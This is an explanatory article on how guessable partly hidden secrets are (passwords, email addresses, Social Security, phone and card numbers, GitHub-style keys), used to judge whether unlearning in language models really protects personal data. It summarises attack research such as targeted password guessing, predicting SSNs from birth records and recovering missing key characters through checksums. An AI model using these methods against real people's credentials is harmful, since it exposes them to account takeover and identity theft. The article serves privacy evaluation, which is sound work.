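A Markov model treats every context separately, so what it learns about the characters after "lewis" doesn't help it with "louis". A neural network can apply what it learns in one context to similar ones. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (2016), Melicher, Ur and colleagues trained one to predict the next character of a password. It often guessed more effectively than grammars and Markov models, especially after the first 10 billion guesses and on passwords created under unusual rules. *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)* (2017) explains how they made the network small enough to run inside a web page, so that people could see how guessable a password was as they typed it.

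The designs that followed came from work on generating images and text. PassGAN used two competing networks, one that produces passwords and another that tries to tell them from real ones. PassGPT had the same architecture as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but its developers trained it from scratch on leaked passwords. *PassGPT+* (2026) starts with a model already trained on ordinary text and then trains it on passwords. This worked significantly better than PassGPT's approach, which suggests that general knowledge of language helps a model predict the passwords people choose.

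General knowledge may not be enough to guess passwords well. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) found that general-purpose language models guessed passwords poorly, despite their fluency. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better. The two results are compatible. Ordinary text contains many names and words but relatively few passwords, so a model may need to see leaked passwords before it learns how people turn names and words into passwords.

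Email addresses are different because ordinary web text is full of them, so a model such as Llama-3-8B has probably learned the common formats without extra help. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that a language model trained on breaches can also use a particular person's details.

### Estimating guess numbers from a sample

Given its probability, biscuit83 comes no later than position 20,000, but it could come much earlier. To find its exact guess number, a researcher would have to count all the candidates ahead of it, which is easy for a weak password but impractical for a strong one. Kelley and colleagues' simulation of about 35 trillion guesses took several days on 64 computers.

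Dell'Amico and Filippone, in *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (2015), found a way to estimate the number without producing the list. They have the model generate n random passwords, each as often as its probability dictates. They then pick out the ones that are more probable than the target and add up

1 / (n × probability of the sampled password)

The sum is an estimate of how many candidates come before the target. In a sample of 10,000, a password with a probability of one in 1,000 will appear about ten times and add 0.1 each time, for a total of about 1. A password with a probability of one in a million will appear in only about one such sample in 100, but will add 100 when it does. Every candidate ahead of the target therefore counts once on average, however rare it is.

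Suppose a sample of four passwords has the probabilities 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The first three are more probable than biscuit83, which has a probability of 0.00005, so they add 25, 250 and 2,500 to the estimated number of candidates that come before it. The fourth is less probable, so it adds nothing. The total is 2,775, well within the limit of 20,000.

Four passwords are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Dell'Amico and Filippone found that between 100 and 1,000 are enough to get the right order of magnitude. With 100,000, the typical error is around 1%. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many passwords. Researchers need to draw the sample only once, and can then estimate the strength of any new password in a fraction of a second. The estimates become unreliable for extremely improbable passwords, because the sample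 contains few passwords of similar probability and each one changes the total a lot. *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Stanek, 2024) made the method slightly more precise and used some extra memory to make it faster.

Sampling let Dell'Amico and Filippone compare guessers over as many as 2⁸⁰ guesses, about a trillion trillion. They trained the guessers on 10 million leaked passwords and tested them on 10,000 random ones from RockYou. For the first 65,000 to a million guesses, the grammar and the backoff model were almost equally good, since both mainly tried the most common passwords in the training data. The grammar then pulled ahead for a while but never found roughly a third of the passwords. Markov models that predict each character from the previous three overtook it, and ones that use only the previous two did best on the strongest passwords. The backoff model was never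 the best but was always fairly close to it.

The experiment also showed a weakness in comparing models by probability, as Ma and colleagues had partly done. A password with a probability of one in 32,768 could be the first guess of one model and the thousandth of another, depending on how each model spreads its probability. Ma and colleagues had warned about this but expected the relation between a password's probability and its guess number, meaning its position in the model's guessing order, to be similar enough across models. Dell'Amico and Filippone found that for improbable passwords it could differ by orders of magnitude. A fair comparison therefore has to use guess numbers.

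### Strength depends on the guesser

If one program guesses a password on its 5,000th try, anyone with the same program and training data can too, so the password is no stronger than that, even if another program needs a billion guesses. A measured guess number is therefore an upper limit on a secret's strength. A better program may need fewer guesses, and may quickly guess a password that no earlier program has found.

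For *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (2015), Ur, Segreti and colleagues hired a password-recovery company to attack passwords that people had created under four sets of rules. The company's experts adjusted their methods as they went. The researchers attacked the same passwords with John the Ripper, a similar program named Hashcat, a grammar and a Markov model. The experts did better than any single program, though often only after billions or trillions of guesses. The programs' default settings made passwords look stronger than they were against a skilled attacker.

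Careful tuning changed the ranking of the methods. The Markov model was slightly ahead at first, but the grammar overtook it on passwords created under typical rules, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues had found. One likely reason is that Ur and colleagues used an improved grammar that could give some probability to pieces it hadn't seen. When well configured, John the Ripper and Hashcat often did about as well as the grammar and the Markov model, although they had done badly in earlier academic comparisons.

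The choice of guessing program usually made little difference to comparisons of large groups of passwords, such as those created under different rules. But the number of guesses needed for an individual password often varied by orders of magnitude between programs, even those that found similar shares of the whole set. This variation is a problem for anyone assessing a request to remove one person's address from a language model.

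Ur and colleagues recommend running several well-configured programs and recording the earliest guess at which any of them finds the password. This gave a realistic and cautious approximation of the experts' performance. Dell'Amico and Filippone likewise suggest reporting the lowest strength estimate from several guessers. An attacker who doesn't know which of four programs will be fastest can take turns between them and need at most four times as many guesses as the fastest one alone. The lowest estimate from four programs therefore understates a password's strength by at most two bits. *MoPE* (2025) combines several expert models in one password guesser.

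A language model is also a guesser of this kind. Like a Markov model, it predicts one symbol at a time, but its symbols are tokens and its context can include a whole page. Ma and colleagues took smoothing and backoff from research on language models. Dell'Amico and Filippone's method should also work on language models, since it needs only random samples from a model and the probability it assigns to any given string.

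Unlearning makes one model worse at guessing one secret. Testing only the edited Llama will therefore make David Lewis's address look hard to guess, even if a grammar that builds addresses from names would produce it in its first few guesses. The edit protects the address only if the model's memory gave an attacker an advantage over the best other guesser.

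## Guessing when part of the secret is known

A guesser who gets "le", ".d", "@email" and ".com" out of a model still has to find the two missing tokens. Password attackers often have a similar problem, because looking over someone's shoulder or recording their typing may reveal only part of a password. Researchers have worked out how much such clues can help in theory and measured how much they help in guessing leaked passwords.

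### What a clue is worth

Suppose a guesser knows David Lewis's name and his employer's domain, and has narrowed his username down to four possibilities:

| Username | Probability | First letter |
|---|---|---|
| david.lewis | 0.4 | d |
| dlewis | 0.3 | d |
| lewisd | 0.2 | l |
| lewis.david | 0.1 | l |

The best first guess is david.lewis, which is right 40% of the time, and going down the list takes two guesses on average. If the guesser learns the first letter, the best first guess is david.lewis if the letter is "d" and lewisd if it is "l". The first guess is then right 60% of the time (0.4 + 0.2), and the average falls to 1.4 guesses.

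The information theorist Erdal Arikan analysed this kind of guessing in 1996. The guesser sees a clue Y that is related to the secret X. The best strategy is to make a separate list for each value of the clue, running from the most to the least probable secret given that value. The average number of guesses is then

G(X|Y) = Σ_y P(y) × Σ_i i × p(i|y)

where p(i|y) is the probability of the i-th candidate on the list for y. Arikan proved that this average always lies between S / (1 + ln M) and S, where M is the number of possible secrets and

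S = Σ_y (Σ_x √P(x, y))²

In the example, the first letter reduces S from 3.78 to 1.98.

A few very strong secrets can distort this average, just as they distort ordinary guessing entropy. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper about making keys from fingerprints and other inexact data, instead use the chance that the best single guess is right. Their *average min-entropy* is

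H∞(X|Y) = −lg Σ_y max_x P(x, y)

The username has a min-entropy of 1.32 bits without the clue and −lg 0.6, or 0.74 bits, with it.

The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and the order matters. Dodis and colleagues give an example with a secret of 1,000 random bits and a clue that is a copy of the secret half of the time and unrelated to it otherwise. An attacker who tries the clue gets in half of the time, so the formula gives just under 1 bit. Averaging the two entropies, 0 bits and 1,000 bits, would give 500 bits, which would wrongly suggest an extremely strong key.

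They also prove a limit on the damage. If the clue can take at most 2ᵇ values, then

H∞(X|Y) ≥ H∞(X) − b

The bound holds because the sum in the definition has at most 2ᵇ terms, one for each value of the clue, and no term can be larger than the probability of the most likely secret. The clue therefore multiplies the chance of a correct first guess by at most 2ᵇ. The first letter of David's username has two possible values, so revealing it could have removed at most one bit of uncertainty, and it removed 0.58.

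For a long random key, this is a meaningful guarantee. If 26 of the 30 random characters in an Acme key are visible, the clue has 62²⁶ possible values, or 154.8 bits. All 30 characters together have 178.6 bits, so at least 23.8 bits remain, which matches the 14.8 million ways to fill in the last four characters. The guarantee also covers clues that aren't characters, so any 20-bit fact about the key, however it is chosen, leaves at least 158 bits.

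The username had only 1.32 bits to begin with. A clue with four possible values could in principle remove all of that uncertainty by taking a different value for each username, and the surviving tokens of an email address have far more than four possible values. The bound therefore falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The guesser may still not know the address, because ".com" could have been many other things and still reveals almost nothing about "wis". Counting the possible values of the surviving tokens therefore can't show whether a predictable secret is safe.

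### Twenty bits of a password

*Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a short clue helps someone guess secrets that people choose. The clue comes from services that tell users whether their password has appeared in a leak. With one such service, Have I Been Pwned, the user's device sends the first 20 bits of the password's hash instead of the password itself. The server returns every leaked hash that starts with those bits, and the device looks for a match. At the time of the study, each prefix matched between 381 and 584 leaked passwords.

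Someone who controls the server and knows whose password it is could use the prefix to guess it. They would go down a list of popular passwords and skip any whose hash starts differently. Li and colleagues proved that, if a username says nothing about its owner's password,

success with q guesses and a b-bit prefix ≤ success with q × 2ᵇ guesses and no prefix

This holds because every password has only one prefix. The q best guesses for each of the 2ᵇ prefixes add up to q × 2ᵇ passwords, and no set of that size can be more probable than the q × 2ᵇ most popular passwords. Ten guesses with a known 20-bit prefix therefore succeed no more often than about 10.5 million guesses without it.

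To see how close an attacker could get to this limit, the researchers took a collection of 1.32 billion leaked username-password pairs, held back 1% of them and attacked random samples of 5,000. The table shows the percentage of accounts broken when the attacker had no other password belonging to the same person:

| What the attacker sees | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
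| No prefix | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 12-bit prefix | 8.2 | 17.5 | 30.7 | 44.4 |
| 16-bit prefix | 17.9 | 33.4 | 47.3 | 59.7 |
| 20-bit prefix | 32.9 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 71.1 |
| 30-bit smoothed label | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

For the ordinary prefixes, success depended almost entirely on the product in the theorem. One guess with a 16-bit prefix (1 × 2^16, or about 66,000) did about as well as ten guesses with a 12-bit prefix (10 × 2^12, or about 41,000). Each known bit therefore seems to help the attacker nearly as much as doubling the number of guesses. Knowing 20 bits lets an attacker break a third of these accounts with one guess, though it would hardly help against a random 178-bit key.

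The last row is for a protocol that Li and colleagues designed to leak less. It files popular passwords under many labels, and the device sends one of the password's labels at random, so that seeing a label doesn't make one popular password much more likely than another. The version in the table protects completely against attackers with up to 100 guesses. Its label is ten bits longer than the prefix used by Have I Been Pwned but reveals far less about the password. For services that store usernames along with passwords, Li and colleagues also proposed sending a prefix of the username's hash instead, which reveals nothing about the password if usernames and passwords are unrelated.

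### Filling in the blanks

Suppressing tokens is more like hiding characters than revealing a hash. In *Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning*, Pasquini, Gangwal and colleagues (2019) hid each character of passwords from a LinkedIn leak with a probability of one half. They kept only the templates with at least four visible and at least five hidden characters. For example, the invented password biscuit83 might become b?sc??t??. They counted about 300 billion ways to fill five gaps. For each template, they then looked up all the leaked passwords that fitted it and measured how many a guesser could find.

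Their own guesser is a neural network that places similar passwords close together on an internal map. Given a template, it finds the matching region of the map and draws candidates from there. The older guessers in the comparison couldn't work from a template, so the researchers had each of them produce 10 billion general guesses and kept the ones that fitted. The table gives the average percentage of matching passwords found, with 30 templates in each row:

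| Passwords in the leak that fit the template | New guesser, 10 million guesses | Several older guessers combined | OMEN, a Markov guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 81.4 | 86.2 | 43.8 |
| 50 to 150 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 27.4 |
| 10 to 15 | 84.8 | 51.0 | 11.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 77.2 | 22.8 | 5.6 |

The older guessers did badly on rare templates because few of their general guesses fit, not necessarily because the gaps were hard to fill. A later paper, *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026), supports this explanation. It adapted an ordinary Markov model with backoff to keep the visible characters fixed while searching for likely ways to fill the gaps. With a million guesses per template, the adapted model found 80% to 89% of the matching passwords in the three more common classes and 41% in the rarest. When the same model made a billion general guesses that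 the researchers then filtered, it found only 47% to 53% in the more common classes and 17% in the rarest.

Zou and colleagues also retested the neural guesser with a million guesses per template instead of ten million. It found about 65% of the passwords in the more common classes but only 28% in the rarest, so the 77% in the original test was probably due in large part to the larger number of guesses, though other settings also differed, including the alphabet and the maximum length. Their own models found 43% and 49% of the passwords in the rarest class. An evaluation of partial erasure could therefore make the missing part look several times safer than it is if it uses a guesser unsuited to filling gaps.

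Some banks ask for only part of a password at each login, such as the second, third and sixth characters, so that an eavesdropper doesn't learn the whole password at once. In *Give Me Letters 2, 3 and 6!*, Aspinall and Just studied how well this works. According to Cloudflare, they used the RockYou leak to build a *projection dictionary*, which covers only the requested positions of each password, and combined it with characters recorded during earlier logins. An attacker needs only the characters requested at the next login. Three random lowercase letters have just 17,576 combinations, and letters from passwords that people choose are easier to guess than random ones.

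The same three characters can also identify the rest of the password if the attacker has a list of likely passwords. In one database that Cloudflare examined, 28% of the passwords shared their three known characters with only one other password, and 8% with two others. These percentages depend on the size of the database, and in a leak as large as RockYou, three characters would usually fit many more passwords. But an attacker with a company's staff list would also have only a short list of candidates.

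### Knowing the person

Information outside the secret can also help a guesser. In *Targeted online password guessing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied attackers who know personal details about their target and a "sister password" that the target used on another site. The researchers allowed 100 guesses per account. According to SC Magazine's *Guessing passwords of targeted users easier than you think, warn researchers*, they guessed the passwords of 73% of ordinary users and more than 32% of security-savvy ones.

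Li and colleagues' hash-prefix experiments also showed this effect. With one guess and no prefix, the attacker broke 41.1% of accounts when they had another leaked password from the same person, compared with 0.7% when they had none. Adding the 20-bit prefix raised the 41.1% to 67.3%. The relative gain was much smaller than for people with no leaked password, because many of the accounts were already easy to break.

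How much a single character helps also depends on what the attacker already knows. Zou and colleagues tested attackers who had the target's name, birthday, email address and similar details. Learning the password's length and one of its characters more than doubled their first-guess success. For attackers who had an old password instead of the personal details, the same clue increased first-guess success by only 62% to 73%. Attackers with personal details did 6% to 14% better when they learned the first character rather than a random one.

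These results come from different collections of passwords, but the differences are large enough to compare:

| What is missing | What the attacker has | Guesses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random characters of an Acme key | The rest of the key | 10 million | 1.1% |
| At least five characters of a password | At least four characters | 10 million | 77% to 86% |
| A whole password | Only the username | 100 | 2.9% |
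| A whole password | Personal details and an old password | 100 | 73% |

How hard it is to guess the missing part of a secret depends more on how well the known information predicts it than on how many characters are missing. For example, the two digits in lewis.david83@email.com can be harder to guess than the seven letters in "wis" and "avid".

### Clues that may be wrong

The clues in the experiments so far were true, but in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, Song, Wagner and Tian (2001) studied a clue that reveals no character for certain. SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer, encrypts what the user types but sends each keystroke as soon as the user presses the key. An eavesdropper can't read the characters but can measure the pauses between them. People usually type two letters within 150 milliseconds if they use different hands, while a letter and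 a digit typed with the same hand take longer. The researchers timed 142 pairs of keys and calculated that a pause reveals, on average, about 1.2 bits of information on which pair the user typed.

Song and colleagues tested this on ten random eight-character passwords that a user had practised typing. They used the pauses to rank all the candidates. Without timings, a search would reach the right password halfway through the list on average. With timings, the median position was about 1% of the way through, and the mean was 2.7%. They describe this as a fiftyfold reduction in search, which fits the median, but the mean implies a little under twentyfold.

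They estimated that a fiftyfold saving would cut the search for an eight-character password of random lowercase letters and digits from 65 days to 1.3 days on a computer of the time. The saving is less than six bits, so it would make no practical difference to a 178-bit key. As with the hash prefixes, the saving matters only for the weaker secret, although here that secret is weak because it is short, not because it is predictable.

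Keystroke timings can also mislead an attacker. When the researchers used one person's data to interpret another's typing, the true password was sometimes within the first 0.1% of the candidate list, but in one case it was 62.3% of the way through. Trying the candidates in random order would have found that password sooner on average.

Zou and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem when they recorded people typing six-digit PINs and used a program to recognize the keys by their sound. They combined the program with a PIN guesser in two ways. One fixed the digits that the program was confident about and let the guesser fill in the others. The other blended the two sets of probabilities at every position, without treating any digit as certain. These are the percentages of PINs found within 100 guesses:

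| Recording | Sound alone | PIN guesser alone | Confident digits fixed | Probabilities blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same keyboard as in training (a Logitech) | 55 | 20 | 90 | 85 |
| Different keyboard from training (two Dell models) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The Logitech test used only 20 PINs, all from the 100 most popular in a leak, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the contrast is still informative. Fixing the digits worked best when the sounds were familiar. On an unfamiliar keyboard, it ruined a guesser that would otherwise have found about a quarter of the PINs, because no guess can succeed if a fixed digit is wrong. Blending avoided this only because the researchers gave the sounds little weight in that case.

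### From passwords to unlearned models

A guesser facing an edited language model is more like the guesser with the keyboard recordings than the one with the password templates. The model writes a complete, plausible address rather than one with two blanks, so the guesser has to work out which tokens are true. In the REVS examples, half of the new addresses had a different domain. Suppose the domain is right half the time and the guesser can fill in the name correctly 90% of the time. If the two are independent, the whole address is right only 45% of the time, but a test that supplied the true domain would give 90%.

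Password templates also show the position and length of each gap. Tokens vary in length, so even a guesser who knows that two are missing doesn't know how many characters to look for. This may not hinder the guesser much. When Zou and colleagues withheld a password's length, their guesser divided its attempts among the three most common lengths that fitted. Learning one character still at least doubled its success within 100,000 guesses.

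Proactive Privacy Amnesia trains the model to give a made-up phone number. A guesser who assumes that some of its digits are true will fail, just like a guesser who fixes the wrong digits of a PIN. The made-up number protects less against a guesser who can check answers and doesn't depend on the model. That guesser can try the number and then go back to a list based on how phone numbers are structured, losing only one guess. A guesser who can't check answers may believe the false number.

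Arikan's formula and average min-entropy still apply when the clue is unreliable, because the clue Y can be anything related to the secret, including a model's error-prone answers. Errors change the probability of each secret given the clue. Researchers would have to measure those probabilities on unlearned models, because the success rates from password templates assume that every visible character is correct. Those rates could be too high for an edited model, since a guesser may not recognize some of its surviving tokens. They could also be too low, because a suppressed token may have left traces in the model, while a hidden character in a template leaves none.

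Li and colleagues could treat usernames and passwords as unrelated because knowing one usually helps only a little with guessing the other. That assumption would fail for names and email addresses, so a good test would give the guesser the owner's name from the start and measure how much the model helps in guessing the address.

The b-bit bound can be useful when the guesser sees only a short answer, because six tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 carry at most 102 bits, however the model chose them. A guesser who downloads Llama-3-8B gets about 8 billion weights, usually stored as 16-bit numbers, so the clue could be as long as 128 billion bits and the bound guarantees nothing. The figure of 23.8 bits for an Acme key with four suppressed characters therefore assumes that the weights contain no trace of those four. Removing the characters from every copy of the training text before training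 would ensure this. If the model has already learned them, somebody has to test whether the edit removed them.

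## How predictable emails, identity numbers and keys are

An Acme key with four missing characters has 14.8 million possible completions, all equally likely because a computer chose the characters at random. People don't choose their email addresses at random, and the US government didn't assign social security numbers at random until 2011.

### Addresses built from names

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested how well someone can guess an email address from its owner's name, using 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails. They left out Enron's own addresses because the pattern of first name, dot, last name made them too easy to predict to be a useful test.

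Even among the other addresses, more than half fitted one of 28 patterns, such as david.lewis, dlewis or davidl. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple rule that makes one guess per person. If it has seen no other address from the same domain, it normally guesses the first initial followed by the surname. If it has seen some, it copies the most common pattern among them. They compared this rule with GPT-Neo, a family of language models whose training data included the Enron emails. Both knew the domain, and the table shows the percentage of addresses they guessed correctly:

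| Other addresses seen from the same domain | Simple rule | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.75 | 11.77 |
| One | 42.90 | 30.54 |
| Two | 45.46 | 35.73 |
| Five | 46.85 | 37.06 |

One colleague's address nearly tripled the rule's success rate, and further examples added little, presumably because many employers use only one format. The rule beat the largest model in every row, although a smaller GPT-Neo, at 16.55%, did slightly better than the rule when neither had an example. Only 17 of the 1,200 addresses that the largest model got right with five examples fitted none of the patterns, so for nearly all of them, someone with a staff directory wouldn't have needed the model.

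These results are for one guess per person. Ten of the 28 patterns apply to a name with two parts and 17 to a name with three, so an attacker who knows the domain can try every pattern that applies in at most 17 guesses. That would find more than half of the addresses.

Without the domain, the same models did very badly. The largest one got 0.59% of the addresses right when given five examples from random domains, compared with 37.06% when the examples came from the right domain. REVS doesn't suppress the domain, which tells the guesser nothing new if they already know where David Lewis works. If they don't know, the domain may be the most useful information the edited model still reveals, at least when it writes the true one.

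Memory mattered more when Huang and colleagues gave the model the 200 tokens that came before the address in the training data. The largest model then wrote 285 addresses correctly (8.80%), and 42 of them matched none of the patterns. Unlearning is most useful for addresses like those 42, because a guesser relying on the patterns would never guess them. GPT-Neo is small by current standards, and accuracy usually rose with size, so a newer model might recall many more.

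### Usernames that are unique but easy to guess

Webmail users choose the part before the @ themselves, which gives them more freedom than most employees have. Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011), in *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, compared 2.6 million Google usernames with the names on their owners' profiles. About 70% of the usernames contained the first name, the last name or both, and more than half matched a simple pattern exactly. (Google's sign-up page suggested usernames based on people's names, which may have raised these shares.) These were the most common patterns:

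| Username for David Lewis | Share of all usernames |
|---|---|
| davidlewis | 13.99% |
| david.lewis | 12.95% |
| davidlewis and some digits | 6.04% |
| dlewis | 3.45% |
| david and some digits | 2.71% |
| dlewis and some digits | 2.58% |
| lewis.david | 2.22% |

Each pattern with digits covers many different usernames, so lewis.david would probably come fourth in a sensible list of guesses. Its pattern isn't among Huang and colleagues' 28, so a guesser who used only those would miss it.

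The guesser can solve that problem with the surviving tokens "le" and ".d". Of the patterns that Perito and colleagues counted, only three start with the surname, a dot and the first initial: lewis.david (2.22%), the same with digits (0.49%) and lewis.d (0.08%). lewis.david accounts for about 80% of their combined share, so the surviving tokens raise its probability from about 2% to about 80%. This estimate is rough because it uses Google username patterns for what may be a company address, ignores odd usernames that happen to fit, and assumes that the guesser knows which tokens are genuine.

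Perito and colleagues mainly studied whether a username identifies one person. They trained a Markov model on 10 million usernames and used it to calculate each one's surprise in bits. In a population of a billion, a username with more than about 30 bits of surprise probably belongs to only one person. At least three quarters of the usernames in every collection they studied exceeded this threshold.

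The highest scores came from their own research institute, INRIA, where almost 75% of usernames scored more than 40 bits. A random 40-bit secret has about a trillion possible values. But INRIA's policy was to join the first and last names, so anyone who knew the policy and a colleague's name could write down the username. The scores were high because the names were rare, but a guesser targeting a particular person already knows the name.

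A nickname is harder to guess from a person's name, but people tend to reuse their nicknames. Some Google users listed their accounts on other sites, which gave the researchers 10,000 pairs of usernames, each pair belonging to one person. It took an average of 4.2 single-character changes to turn one username in a pair into the other, compared with 12 for usernames of unrelated people. If David calls himself quokka.biscuit on an auction site, that username is a good starting point for guessing his email address.

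Digits aren't always arbitrary either. More than 18% of the usernames combined a name with digits, most often two (40% of these cases) or four (20%), which the researchers took as a sign of birth years and birthdays. The two digits in lewis.david83@email.com have 100 possible values, but only a few are likely if the guesser knows roughly how old David is.

### Social security numbers

If a token holds three digits, suppressing it leaves 1,000 candidates, and suppressing two such tokens leaves a million (19.9 bits). These counts apply to the social security numbers on which REVS did so well, because Ashuach and colleagues assigned 40 random numbers to fictional people, and nothing about a person helped to predict the number. Real numbers issued before June 2011 are much easier to predict.

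A US Social Security number such as 000-12-3456 (invented, as no real one starts with 000) has three parts. Under the old system, the first three digits depended on the state where the person applied. The next two changed slowly in a published order, and the last four counted up from 0001 to 9999. In 1989, the government began a nationwide extension of a programme that let parents apply for a number when they registered a birth. The programme was meant to prevent fraud, but it also tied most children's numbers closely to when and where they were born.

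Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, showed how much this reveals. The government published the numbers of people who had died, along with their dates of birth. People born in the same state at about the same time had similar numbers, so the numbers of the dead could be used to predict those of others. The researchers tested their predictions on more than half a million of the published records, leaving out the record they were trying to predict each time:

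| What they predicted | Born 1973–1988 | Born 1989–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First five digits, with one guess | 7% | 44% |
| Whole number, within 100 guesses | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| Whole number, within 1,000 guesses | 0.8% | 8.5% |

If the nine digits were random, 1,000 guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right number. Success rates also differed greatly between states. Numbers were easier to follow in small states because fewer births made them advance more slowly. One guess at the first five digits was right for 90% of people born in Vermont in 1995, but for only 2% of those born in California in 1980. Acquisti and Gross put the theoretical entropy of a number at 30 bits, and found that knowing the pattern reduced it to as little as 11 bits in some states.

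The predictions also worked for living people. The researchers took the birth details of 621 students from a social network and had their guesses checked against university records, learning only the overall success rate. They got the first five digits right for 6.3% of the students. Most of the students came from populous states and were born before the new programme began. The rate was comparable to that for dead people with similar birth details.

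The protection a method gives one of these numbers therefore depends on which digits it suppresses. The first five have up to 100,000 combinations, but for the younger group a single guess was right 44% of the time, which is about 1.2 bits of min-entropy. US lawmakers had proposed hiding these digits in public documents and leaving the last four visible. Acquisti and Gross considered this misguided because it hides the part that is easiest to infer. A method that suppressed only these five digits would have the same weakness. Suppressing only the last four would leave at most 10,000 candidates, some of them much likelier than others if the guesser knows the person's date of birth.

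An attacker also doesn't need every token if whoever checks the string tolerates mistakes. Acquisti and Gross report that credit agencies were known to accept enquiries in which only seven of the nine digits were right. By that standard, ten or fewer guesses would have been enough for 9.2% of the numbers issued after 1988.

The Social Security Administration began assigning numbers randomly on June 25, 2011. The first three digits of a new number no longer indicate a state, and about 420 million numbers are available. A guesser with 1,000 tries would have about a 1 in 420,000 chance of finding a newly issued number, even if they knew the details of the person's birth. If a method suppresses two groups of three digits in such a number, close to a million candidates remain. An attack with 100 online guesses would then fail 99.99% of the time, but one with a million guesses, the upper estimate,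 would find the number.

The change protects only people who got their numbers afterwards. According to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, existing holders keep their old numbers. Most adults born in the United States therefore still have a number from the predictable system.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

A US phone number has a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange and four final digits. Neither of the first two groups can begin with 0 or 1, so there are about 6.4 billion possible numbers. A person's home address suggests an area code, though people often keep a mobile number when they move. Desk phones in one office may share all but the last few digits. Suppressing the area code may therefore hide very little, while suppressing the last four digits leaves 10,000 candidates (13.3 bits), and those digits usually have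 no connection with the owner's name.

There is less evidence on how predictable phone numbers are in practice. Huang and colleagues avoided them because collecting them might create new privacy risks. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) collected 3,113 pairs of names and phone numbers from the Enron emails, but it tested whether models leak the numbers, not how well someone could guess them without a model.

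A payment card number usually has 16 digits. The first six or eight identify the issuer, and the last is a *check digit*, calculated from the others to catch typing errors. The PCI Security Standards Council, the card industry's security body, explains the official rules for shortening card numbers in *What are acceptable formats for truncation of primary account numbers?*. The basic limit is that a business may keep at most the first six and last four digits.

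This leaves six missing digits, or a million combinations. But the check digit is among the four that remain, and exactly one in ten combinations agrees with it, so only 100,000 are possible (16.6 bits). For 16-digit Discover cards, the rules allow a business to remove as few as four digits. That leaves 10,000 combinations, of which 1,000 pass the check. In both cases, the check digit gives the guesser 3.3 bits of information.

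The PCI Security Standards Council also warns businesses against keeping differently shortened versions of the same card number, because someone could combine them to recover more digits. Partial unlearning could have the same problem. If two companies train models on the same web page and each suppresses a different part of the same secret, someone could combine the models' outputs to recover all of it, even if each model is safe by itself.

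### Keys, prefixes and checksums

The Acme keys are modelled on GitHub's access keys, which have 36 characters after the prefix. The first 30 are random and determine the last six, a checksum that makes the key longer but no harder to guess. A key therefore has 178 bits of entropy, rather than the 214 it would have if all 36 characters were random.

GitHub's older keys were 40 characters long and used only the digits and the letters a to f, so scanners could easily confuse them with other kinds of code. The new keys are the same length but start with a prefix, which the company expected to reduce false alarms to 0.5% on its own. They also draw on 62 characters instead of 16, which raised the entropy from 160 bits to 178 despite the fixed parts. Keys for npm, a service for sharing JavaScript code, went from 128 bits to 178 when they adopted the same design, according to GitHub's *Announcing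 npm’s new access token format*.

The larger alphabet matters even more when only a few characters are missing. Four missing characters leave 65,536 possibilities in one of the older GitHub keys and 14.8 million in a newer one. Two suppressed tokens might cover four to six characters, and the table also includes eight for comparison:

| Missing random characters | Candidates | Bits | Chance of success with a million guesses | Candidates left if the checksum survives |
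|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 million | 23.8 | 6.8% | 1 |
| 6 | 57 billion | 35.7 | 1 in 57,000 | about 14 |
| 8 | 218 trillion | 47.6 | 1 in 218 million | about 51,000 |

Excluding the last column, six missing characters are enough against even a million online guesses, but neither four nor six would be enough against an offline attack with 100 trillion guesses.

The last column is much less reassuring. The checksum has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, so a wrong completion is very unlikely to match it. With four characters missing, the true completion is almost certainly the only one that fits. A guesser can verify the checksum without contacting GitHub's servers, so the limits on those servers don't restrict this way of ruling out guesses.

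A surviving checksum can therefore undo the protection from suppressing a few random characters. Suppressing the checksum alone would add no protection, since anyone with the 30 random characters could recalculate it. The estimate of 23.8 bits holds only if the method suppresses the checksum along with the four random characters. A rule that picks the two rarest tokens can't ensure this, because it doesn't account for how the parts of a key are related.

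Other keys contain even more redundancy. Nadia Heninger and Hovav Shacham showed in 2009 that a fraction of the bits of a private key for RSA, a widely used encryption system, can be enough to rebuild the whole key.

Key formats also change. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began issuing keys of around 520 characters, about 13 times as long as the old ones, to programs known as GitHub Apps. The prefix "ghs_" stays the same, but the program's ID number and a signed block of data now follow it. The block includes details of the program and of the installation it can access. Someone who knew those details could probably fill in some missing characters, but not characters from the signature. Even in a key this long, suppressing two tokens might hide nothing from that person if both tokens are in the predictable part. GitHub advises developers not to rely on the length or content of its keys. Anyone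 estimating how hard a key is to guess should at least check its format.

### Replacing a leaked secret

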